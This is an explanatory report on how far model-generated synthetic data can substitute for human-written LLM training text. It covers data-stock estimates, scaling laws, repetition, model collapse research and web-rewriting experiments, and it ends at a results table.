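# How far synthetic data can replace human-written training data

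## What it would mean for generated data to replace human text

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (units of text, each about 0.8 of an English word), adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. People wrote most of that text, which includes web pages, books, papers and code. Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote, either from scratch or by reworking a human document. Developers already use a good deal of it, but it is still unclear how far it can replace human writing without making the resulting models worse.

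Generated data is attractive because models can produce so much of it. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The paper cites a report that OpenAI's models were already producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, as a by-product of ordinary use.

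### The human stock

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the 2024 stock of public human-written text good enough to train on at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Its 80% interval for the year in which developers would be using all of that text ran from 2026 to 2032.

Villalobos and colleagues took Google's index to contain about 250 billion pages, with roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion tokens. They judged 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text to be usable, then multiplied the result by up to five because a model can train on the same text more than once.

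Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already counts repeats. Epoch AI says that repetition raised the estimate by a factor of two to five, so the stock of distinct tokens is probably more like 60 to 150 trillion. Multiplying the 300 trillion again to allow for repetition would count the repeats twice.

Epoch AI does not seem to have revised the figure since. Its page on the question still carries the 2024 analysis, and the recent entries in its *Data Insights*, which run to 3 December 2026, include no new estimate of the stock. Its projected dates have changed somewhat. In *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, it wrote that general-purpose public text could plausibly run out before 2027, though it expected data of all kinds to last beyond 2030. All these dates are uncertain. In 2022 Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, and it later moved the date to 2028, partly because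 carefully filtered web pages worked better than curated collections.

### What a fixed stock does to scaling

Why should a developer need more text every year? The usual answer comes from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the results of several hundred training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added when the model is too small to hold the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the loss added when it has seen too little text. Both terms shrink slowly as N and D grow.

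Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP (arithmetic operations), because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. With a fixed amount of compute, a bigger model must therefore train on less text. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues tested by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size, on the same compute. However, the formula they fitted for the model's loss, L, implied a ratio nearer 70. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traced the discrepancy to fitting software that had stopped too early. The corrected formula, L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658, brings the ratio back to about 20. Because the two exponents are nearly equal,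 the best ratio hardly changes with scale, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows.

Substituting D = 20N into 6ND shows that the amount of text a developer wants grows with the square root of compute. The largest known training run in a 2026 summary by Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all of that had gone into a single pass over text at the recommended ratio, the run would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. A hundred times the compute would call for about 410 trillion, which is more than the estimated stock. Developers also tend to "overtrain", using a smaller model and more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the recommended ratio, Grok 4's compute would call for about 90 trillion tokens, which is already well inside the range for distinct human text.

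If D then stops at 300 trillion, a developer can still enlarge the model. The table applies the corrected formula to that case, starting from 15 trillion parameters, and compares it with one in which the amount of text grows along with the model.

| Compute, relative to the first row | Loss above E, text fixed at 300 trillion tokens | Loss above E, text growing with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.023 | 0.023 |
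| 10× | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 100× | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 1,000× | 0.012 | 0.007 |

With fixed text, the first tenfold increase in compute loses almost nothing. After that, the data term dominates and stays at about 0.011, a floor that even unlimited compute could not get below. With unlimited text, about 80 times the starting compute would do as well. Epoch AI's similar calculation gave about two further orders of magnitude before a plateau. Beyond their general pattern, these numbers deserve little trust, because they extrapolate from runs of at most 500 billion tokens and the standard error on E alone is 0.03, larger than anything in the table. They also don't account for practicality, including the cost of running the 100× model, which would have 1.5 quadrillion parameters with fixed text.

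### How far repetition helps

The easiest way for a developer to get more training tokens is to repeat the text it already has. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much repetition helps. One of their larger models, with 8.7 billion parameters, made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. By their fitted formula, four passes over a dataset are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. The formula also implies that the gains fade quickly after about 16 passes, and that no amount of repetition is worth more than one pass over 16 times as much fresh text.

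That formula can only level off as data is repeated, but a model that sees the same documents too often gets worse at predicting new ones. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore keep the original law and add a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of repeats times the number of parameters, N, divided by the number of distinct tokens, so it is greatest for large models trained on small collections. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the fullest version of their law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes over the data, while the 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. They trained both models, and the one their law recommended was clearly better at predicting held-out text.

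The most detailed measurements of the value of repeated text come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. A token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeats fell to half after four or five passes when the budget was 20 training tokens per parameter or less, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With half a billion distinct tokens, their fitted law predicts that loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and that more compute raises the loss however the developer divides it between model size and passes. The models were small, with at most about 2 billion parameters, and were all trained with one recipe.

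Changing the training recipe can move the limit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used up to thirty times the usual weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match the best loss this approach can reach. But their main experiments used 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the stock of human text, and the claim that the gain persists at larger sizes rests on extrapolation.

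Repeating text probably stretches the supply by a single-digit multiple, and the 300 trillion figure already includes much of that gain. Kim and colleagues cite growth of 3% a year for web text and a factor of four a year for pretraining compute. At that rate of compute growth, the amount of text a developer wants doubles every year, so a fivefold increase in supply lasts a little over two years.

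### Kinds of synthetic data

The term "synthetic data" covers at least four practices, and evidence about one often says little about the others.

Unfiltered model output is data that a generator (the model that writes the data) produces and nobody checks. Developers may collect it deliberately, but they also pick it up by accident from the web. To limit accidental collection, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, kept only web pages archived before 2023. Unfiltered output is the usual setting for model collapse, in which models get worse over successive generations as they train on earlier models' output.

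In rewriting, a generator restates a human document in another form, and the target model trains on the result. Roberts and colleagues used four forms: a mathematical exposition, a list of questions and answers, a table, and a tutorial. In principle, the generator changes only the presentation, and the facts still come from the person who wrote the document.

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The student can learn what the teacher learned from text that the student never saw.

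Finally, a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep only the answers that a verifier accepts. A verifier is anything that checks an answer, such as unit tests for a program, a proof checker for a theorem, or another model acting as judge.

Real pipelines mix rewriting with distillation. In one of their two settings, Roberts and colleagues used rewrites from SmolLM2-1.7B, a model trained on 11 trillion tokens that included better mathematics and code than the web pages it was rewriting. A target model trained on those rewrites also receives some distillation, so part of the apparent benefit of rewriting may come from the generator's better training data.

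### Three tests of substitution

Chai and Xiong's method for repeated tokens can also measure how much a generated token is worth relative to a fresh human one. It estimates how much fresh text would have produced the same loss, subtracts the human text the model started with, and divides by the number of generated tokens. A result of 1 means full substitution, and 0 means the generated tokens were useless. This standard may be stricter than a developer needs. Once the fresh text runs out, the alternative to a generated token is a fifth or tenth pass over an old one, so a generated token worth half a fresh one could still be the better choice, though generating it takes extra compute.

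A separate test is whether the target model can surpass the model that generated its training data. If it cannot, synthetic data helps weaker developers catch up but does very little for whoever has the best model. Roberts and colleagues report target models that outperform their rewriters on several kinds of web text, so the generator's level is at least not a hard limit.

Quality also may not hold over many generations of models, when each model's output helps train the next. A loss too small to notice in one round could compound over ten, and a single-round experiment cannot rule that out.

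Success on one test does not imply success on another. Distillation from a much stronger model may improve the student a great deal per token and still leave it weaker than its teacher. A system that trains on its own verified proofs may far surpass its starting point, but that is almost no evidence of how useful generated prose is for training.

### The information objection

Much of the scepticism rests on a simple argument. Suppose a model's training text never mentions the depth of a certain lake. The model can still generate a thousand pages about the lake, and some may state the right depth by luck. But nothing distinguishes those pages from the rest, so a second model trained on all of them can't state the depth any more reliably than the first.

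The data processing inequality from information theory makes this precise. Let X be the facts of interest, D the training data (here the text itself, not the number of tokens) and Z the trained model. If the model learns about X only through D, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Each generation can contain at most as much information about X as the previous one, and generally contains less because sampling and training are imperfect. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026), a work on simulated physical measurements, compares the process to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but not resolution.

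The inequality is a theorem, so it is true wherever its assumptions hold, but how often they hold is open to dispute. Useful signal can enter in at least three ways.

The most obvious source of new information in generated text is the generator's other training data. If the generator was trained on a survey of a lake and the target model was not, the generated pages contain information that is new to the target. This is why distillation works, and why it is of limited use to the developer of the strongest model, who has no generator with broader training data to use.

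A verifier or an environment can also supply information. Li and colleagues call this outside signal S and extend the bound to I(X;D) + I(X;S|D), where the second term is the information the signal adds to the data. Random sampling produces guesses, and the verifier selects the good ones. In the lake example, someone measures the depth and discards the pages that get it wrong. The signal must stay independent of the model, however. Li and colleagues describe a judging model trained repeatedly on its own verdicts, which rejected more of the same answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Even a stable verifier has limits. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that, in the simple case of linear regression, filtering brings early gains but the model eventually settles on the verifier's own estimate, including its errors.

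The remaining route is computation, where the objection is weaker than it looks because the inequality does not account for how hard information is to extract. If the text gives the lake's volume and surface area, it already contains the average depth by the inequality's measure. A generator that does the division adds no information in that sense, but it does add a fact for a model that would never have done the division. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became superhuman without learning from any human games. Its only inputs were the rules and a learning procedure, both short, so by the classical measures it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and they show that computation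 can increase it. They add that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

Computation can help even when it derives nothing new. Kim and colleagues trained a model on the outputs of another with the same architecture and the same underlying data, and the second model had a lower loss than the first, even though no new facts had been added. The most likely explanation, which the time-series work also gives for its own gains, is that a generator smooths out chance variation in a small sample, much as a curve fitted to scattered points can be a better guide than the points themselves.

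How much the objection matters therefore depends on the content. A developer can in principle use compute to derive a theorem, a working program or the lake's average depth from what is already in the text. The lake's maximum depth does not follow from its volume and area, so a model can learn it only if someone measures it and the result reaches the training data.

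## The case that training on generated data degrades models

The data processing inequality rules out gains from a model's own unchecked output, but it does not determine how much a model loses or how quickly. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known answer in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They argue that when each model trains on its predecessor's output, rare content disappears early (early model collapse), and later models converge on a narrow range of outputs with little resemblance to the original data (late model collapse). They describe the damage as irreversible.

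### How the errors build up

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error. The main one is sampling error, which arises because any finite dataset leaves something out. A model may also be too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to measurements with two peaks. Finally, the training procedure can introduce biases that would remain even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. These errors accumulate when each model is trained on the previous model's output.

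Sampling alone can remove rare content. Suppose a fact appears once in a corpus, and an ideal model reproduces the frequency of every fact exactly. If the model generates a new corpus of the same size, there is a 37% chance that the fact will be missing, and then no later model can learn it. After ten generations, only about 16% of the facts that appeared once in the original would survive, compared with 82% of those that appeared ten times. These percentages are nearly the same whether the corpus contains a million facts or a trillion, so a larger corpus doesn't protect facts that appear this rarely. Real language models don't reproduce frequencies exactly, and they can sometimes infer a fact they never saw, but rare content is still the most likely to be lost.

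Late collapse can be illustrated by repeatedly fitting a normal distribution (a bell curve) to its own samples. In each generation, 100 samples are drawn from the current curve, and their estimated mean and variance define the next one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, this estimate tends to be slightly low, and with 100 samples its expected value is 99% of the true variance. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. The variance in a typical run is lower, at about 13% of the original, because a few runs with high variance pull up the average. The mean also drifts from its starting value by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the root-mean-square across runs).

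Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but in a typical run the variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

The speed of collapse depends on the number of samples, n, because each generation loses 1/n of the expected variance. With a million samples, losing 1% takes about 10,000 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies how fast the dataset must grow to prevent collapse, and finds that it must grow faster when the estimates are biased. Starting from 100 samples, doubling the number each generation would preserve about 98% of the variance indefinitely. Adding 100 samples each generation would only slow the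 decline, though 95% would remain after 100 generations.

### The language-model experiment

In their language test, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the articles, had it continue each 64-token block with another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on these continuations, a dataset the same size as the original. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on real articles.

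Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no original text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", though the paper doesn't explain how the 20 fits with the 34. The degradation was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. The researchers ran each experiment five times and published sample outputs up to generation 9, in which a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

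The samples are more alarming than the scores, because even later models trained without any original text predicted the articles far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. Some of the damage may also come from the researchers' use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search selects highly probable continuations, so it discards unusual phrasing before the next model trains. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the result, however, because penalising repeated phrases roughly doubled the perplexity.

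### Keeping the human data

Developers have little reason to discard human text after training one model on it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared two ways of training successive models: replacing the entire dataset with the previous model's output, and accumulating data by adding that output to everything used before.

They work out the difference for linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of weights, w, from inputs and noisy labels. The first model trains on one batch of real data. Each model then labels a new batch for the next model, with the same inputs and fresh noise. Let eₙ be the error that the noise in batch n would cause in a model trained on that batch alone. If each new batch replaces the previous one, wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ, so every past error remains at full size. The errors are independent, so their variances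 add, and after n generations the expected squared error is n times the first model's.

Under accumulating, model n trains on n batches, and its estimate is the average of what each batch would give separately. The older n − 1 batches together give wₙ₋₁, and the newest gives wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. So

wₙ = [(n − 1)wₙ₋₁ + (wₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The newest noise is scaled to 1/n of its size, so it adds 1/n² to the squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's. Its middle column covers a developer who discards the human data but generates one more batch each time, so the dataset is as large as it would be if the data accumulated.

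| Generation | Replacing | Replacing with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) shows that the same bound holds for a large family of standard statistical models.

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded here, but the synthetic data is still a poor substitute for human data. The best model in this series is the first, which was trained only on human data. Adding synthetic data makes the estimate up to 64% worse, whereas 100 batches of human data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's.

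Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. At every model size, loss rose with each generation when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when synthetic data was added to it. Some of that improvement may reflect longer training, since the models trained on accumulated data made a pass over a larger dataset each time. When the researchers discarded the original stories but let the synthetic dataset grow to the same size, the models still got worse, though more slowly. TinyStories is also a slightly odd test of human data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. With a generator of face images, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

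Training on all the accumulated data also takes more compute each time. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) added a workflow in which the data accumulates but each model trains on a fixed-size subset. They compared it with replacing the data and with training on all of it, using Gaussian estimation, kernel density estimation (which estimates a distribution by smoothing over the samples) and language-model fine-tuning. Replacing the data led to collapse every time. Training on all the accumulated data kept the models stable even as the human share approached zero. With fixed-size subsets, the loss worsened slowly.

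The fixed budget is probably the most realistic of these setups, and under it generated text does displace human text. If each generation adds as much data as the original human dataset contained, a random subset is only a tenth human by the tenth generation. But a developer who knows which text is human can keep all of it in the subset.

### When a small share does harm

The most pessimistic result comes from *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which shows that even one synthetic example per 1,000 can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

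The theorem is about supervised regression. It assumes that the synthetic labels follow a different rule from the human ones, that the gap between the rules doesn't close as the data grows, and that the model trains on the mixture without distinguishing synthetic labels from human ones. Given unlimited data, such a model learns a weighted average of the two rules. If p is the synthetic share of the data and c² is the squared error of the synthetic rule on its own, the model's error can't fall below p²c².

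The theorem establishes that a floor exists for any fixed share of synthetic data, and the floor grows with the square of that share. At 0.1%, it is a millionth of c², so more data keeps helping until the model is almost perfect, whereas at 50% it is a quarter of c², which would be a serious problem. People who quote the 0.1% figure without the formula make it sound much worse than it is.

This result is compatible with the π²/6 bound because the generators make different kinds of errors. In the accumulating regression, each batch contains new random errors, which partly cancel. Dohmatob and colleagues assume an error that is the same in every example, so averaging does not remove it.

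Results from larger experiments on language models are less worrying, at least for a single generation. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on synthetic data doesn't necessarily raise the loss on held-out text. However, most of the benefits came from rewritten human documents. Textbook-style text that a model generated from scratch often made the model trained on it worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

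### What counts as collapse

Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three are based on average loss, and count as collapse either any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Four are based on the model's output, where collapse means that variety shrinks, distinct kinds of content blur together, rare content disappears, or the model produces things that the real data never contained. The last is based on changes in the scaling law.

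Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In one experiment on image generation, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only error that grows without limit, so they took the same result as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examine the OPT-125m experiment. By their reading of an earlier version of the paper, perplexity rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That counts as collapse if the term covers the appearance of text that the original model would never have produced, but not if it means perplexity growing without limit. They also point out that in the Gaussian theorem the distance from the original grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the variance or the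 tails disappear.

Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average loss will not increase catastrophically, because developers accumulate data and filter it better each year. In a simple model of repeated sampling, they find that the time to total collapse grows with the size of the dataset, and they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing it begin. But if developers replaced the data, many facts that appeared only once would vanish in the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare content, though they don't know how much or how fast.

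All four works in this reply, from the regression proof to the position paper, share authors. Xie and Hu (2026) still take the pessimistic view in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, writing that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. They don't distinguish the floor in the regression theorem from the loss of variety when synthetic data replaces earlier data, though these are very different harms.

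### How much human data is enough

In the Gaussian example, a small share of human data preserves most of the variance. If one of the 100 samples in each generation comes fresh from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 66% of its original value instead of falling to zero. With ten fresh samples it settles at about 95%, which is consistent with the minor degradation in the OPT-125m runs that kept 10% of the original data. One fresh sample per generation would keep the expected variance at about two-thirds even alongside a million generated samples, because fresh samples correct the fit more strongly the further it drifts from the original distribution.

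But the resulting model is still inaccurate. With one fresh sample in 100, its estimated mean is off by about 0.58 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.1 for a model trained on 100 human samples.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, analyze groups of models that train on each other's output and conclude that collapse depends on which models learn from which. If every model gets information, directly or indirectly, from a stable source such as human data, error stays under control however many rounds of training there are. But a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even one that also has a stable source.

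Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, find that the amount of human data required is larger than earlier work implied. They treat a model as a probability distribution over n possible outcomes and ask what ratio of human to synthetic data guarantees that it settles near a stable point. Earlier work measured nearness by Euclidean distance, which can be small even between very different distributions when there are many outcomes. For example, if two distributions over 50,000 outcomes are each spread evenly over a different half, they don't overlap at all, but the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.009. The Fisher-Rao distance, which depends on how much the distributions overlap, is π/2, the largest value possible. To guarantee an error of order 1/n in Fisher-Rao distance, Marchi and colleagues choose a ratio that grows faster than n^2.5, whereas growth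 in proportion to n seemed sufficient under Euclidean distance.

Taken literally, the requirement is impractical. At the standard sampling temperature, it implies more than 2n² human samples for each synthetic one, where n is the number of possible outcomes. That is more than eight for a coin toss and more than five billion for 50,000 outcomes. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model could remain stable with far fewer human samples.

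The answers differ mainly because the results guarantee different things. In the Gaussian example, fresh samples only have to keep two numbers from drifting, and the errors are random. Marchi and colleagues want a guarantee that covers every outcome, including the rarest, even with worst-case training errors. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) had already found that collapse always happens on synthetic data alone and that mixtures need a carefully chosen amount of synthetic data. It seems likely that a small supply of human data prevents runaway drift, while keeping rare content accurate takes much more. Nobody has turned either result into a usable ratio of human to synthetic data for a large language model.

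### Machine-written text on the web

Developers may not know which of their training text was written by people. Shumailov and colleagues warn that machine-written pages will contaminate future web crawls, giving an advantage to companies that collected their data early. Wu and colleagues write that a significant fraction of scraped text is already machine-written, but they give no figure. OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which Schaeffer and colleagues put at about a thousandth of what people produced. But that count includes private conversations, so it is a poor guide to how much text on the web is machine-written.

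The direct test of harm would train identical models on equal amounts of text from older and newer crawls, then compare them on human writing that neither had seen. The experiments above instead use synthetic data that researchers generated on purpose, in known proportions and usually with a single generator.

The theory suggests that runaway errors are unlikely with web text, because new text is added to the old instead of replacing it. Shared biases are a more plausible problem, because a few popular models probably write much of the machine-written text, and the biases they have in common would not average out. If a third of a crawl were machine-written and all of it had the same bias, the regression formula would put the error floor at c²/9.

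New contamination can't damage the copies of the older web that developers already have. Even if they stopped collecting new web text, the 3% annual growth that Kim and colleagues cite suggests that they would forgo only about 3% of the stock each year. But the old copies don't cover later events, so developers would still need a way to find reliable new text, or a verifier to filter the rest.

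## The case that rewriting can stretch the human stock

Developers can also get more out of the human text they already have by rewriting it. Every rewrite starts from something a person wrote, so errors are less likely to build up than when a model trains on text it generated from scratch. The amount of human text that rewriting can save depends heavily on what the developer started with.

### What a rewrite changes

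Suppose a document reads: "The 1974 survey found a maximum depth of 61 metres off the north shore. The lake covers 12 square kilometres and holds 0.3 cubic kilometres of water." A generator prompted for questions and answers might write: "Where is the lake deepest? Off the north shore, where surveyors measured 61 metres in 1974." The facts are the same, but the target model learns to produce them in response to a question. A generator prompted for a mathematical exposition might divide the volume by the area to get an average depth of 25 metres.

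Rewriting may work better than repetition because a model that sees one sentence ten times can lower its loss by memorising the wording, while ten different wordings share only the facts. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) reports a comparison by the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. They found that ten rewrites seen once each worked at least as well as one rewrite seen ten times.

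Generators also make mistakes. Roberts and colleagues published ten sample documents with their rewrites, and several of the rewrites contain bad arithmetic or invented details. One dates the creation of an African development programme to 1999, a year that isn't in the original. The researchers didn't measure how common such errors are.

### From synthetic textbooks to rewritten web pages

Researchers first made synthetic pretraining data by generating new material instead of rewriting existing text. Microsoft's phi-1 (2023) had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style data. According to Tramel, it solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, rivalling models ten times its size. Phi-4 (2024) used about 400 billion synthetic tokens, roughly 40% of its training data. Tramel argues that this approach can't produce the trillions of tokens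 that large models need, because someone has to list everything a model should know, and the web already covers most of it.

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) drew their range of topics from the web by having a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in four styles. According to Tramel, 85 billion tokens of the rewritten text were as useful for training as about 300 billion tokens of the original. Large developers soon adopted the method. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion, or 30%, are synthetic.

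### How much rewritten text to use

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports a best share of rewrites close to that 30%, based on over a thousand trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. When the generator rewrote pages in a clear, encyclopedic style, the best mixture was consistently about 30% rewrites. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones. With large data budgets, models trained on one-third rewrites reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewrites was no better than training only on web text, and the fitted curves suggest it would be worse for larger models.

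The human text in these experiments was unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that few developers would use without filtering it first. A generator that rewrites a page in clear prose also removes menus, spam and broken sentences, so part of the speed-up probably comes from cleaning that a good filter would also do.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are more pessimistic. They ask how much a derived token, whether a repeat or a paraphrase, is worth relative to a fresh one, and put the answer into the usual scaling law:

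L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ the number of derived tokens, and η the value of each derived token, between 0 and 1. In the experiments, η falls as D′ grows, so the total contribution, ηD′, approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is lower for larger models and for models with more fresh text per parameter. The table uses the fitted values to show the most that unlimited derived text could add, as a multiple of the original corpus, for models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

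| Target model | Unlimited repetition | Unlimited paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 11 | 18 |
| 600 million parameters | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 0.03 |

On these numbers, paraphrasing works very well for tiny models and is nearly useless at 7 billion parameters. But the largest model in the experiments had 600 million parameters, so the last row is an extrapolation. It would also be odd if exact copies were worth fifty times as much as paraphrases. Paraphrasing may help larger models less because all the paraphrases came from a single 1.7-billion-parameter generator, and a larger model may have little left to learn from its prose.

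### A scaling law that counts the cost of rewriting

Neither of these studies charges for the compute that generates the rewrites. Roberts and colleagues do, and they fit a law that predicts loss from the rewrite fraction, R, the share of training tokens that are rewrites:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

Here D counts all training tokens, human and rewritten, and T is the number of distinct human tokens available. The first two terms are the familiar penalties for a small model and a short training run. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data:

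E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The formula splits the test text into a part that the human training data covers better, with weight λₙ, and a part that the rewrites cover better, with weight λₛ. The constants ρₙ and ρₛ measure how well the other source covers each part. As R rises, the first logarithm adds loss because there is less human text in the mixture, and the second removes loss because there are more rewrites.

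The last term is a penalty for repetition, adapted from the one that Lovelace and colleagues proposed:

F = P(1 − R)^s × max(0, (1 − R)D/T − 1)

The run contains (1 − R)D human tokens, so it makes (1 − R)D/T passes over the human text, and the penalty starts after the first pass. P and s are fitted constants. Rewrites never incur this penalty because the target model trains on each one only once.

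The total compute is

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

where Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the generator. For each rewritten token, the generator spends about 2Nᵣ FLOP reading the source and another 2Nᵣ writing the new version, assuming both are the same length. Dividing the second term by the first gives the overhead, (2/3) × R × Nᵣ/N. At a rewrite fraction of 32%, this is 21% of training compute if the generator and target are the same size, but only 1.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter generator and a 22-billion-parameter target. The formula leaves out the cost of training the generator.

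Tramel estimates that generating Nemotron-CC's synthetic tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 15% as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus. That estimate leaves out the compute the model uses to read the source text, which would raise the figure to about 30%. A developer can spread this compute over every model trained on the corpus.

### Results with plenty of human text

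In the first of their two settings, Roberts and colleagues had more human text than they could use, drawn from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. SmolLM2-1.7B generated the rewrites. The best rewrite fraction rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22, mainly because rewriting took less compute relative to training. At the smaller budget, the best target model has only about 290 million parameters, so a 32% fraction would more than double the run's compute.

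They fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, then tested it by training four 22-billion-parameter models on 76 billion tokens each. The table gives their scores in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. "General text" is an average over 16 sources. The maths and code columns measure how well the model predicts reference solutions, not whether it can solve the problems.

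| Model | General text | Maths | Code | Question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| Rewrites only | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| Generator | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |

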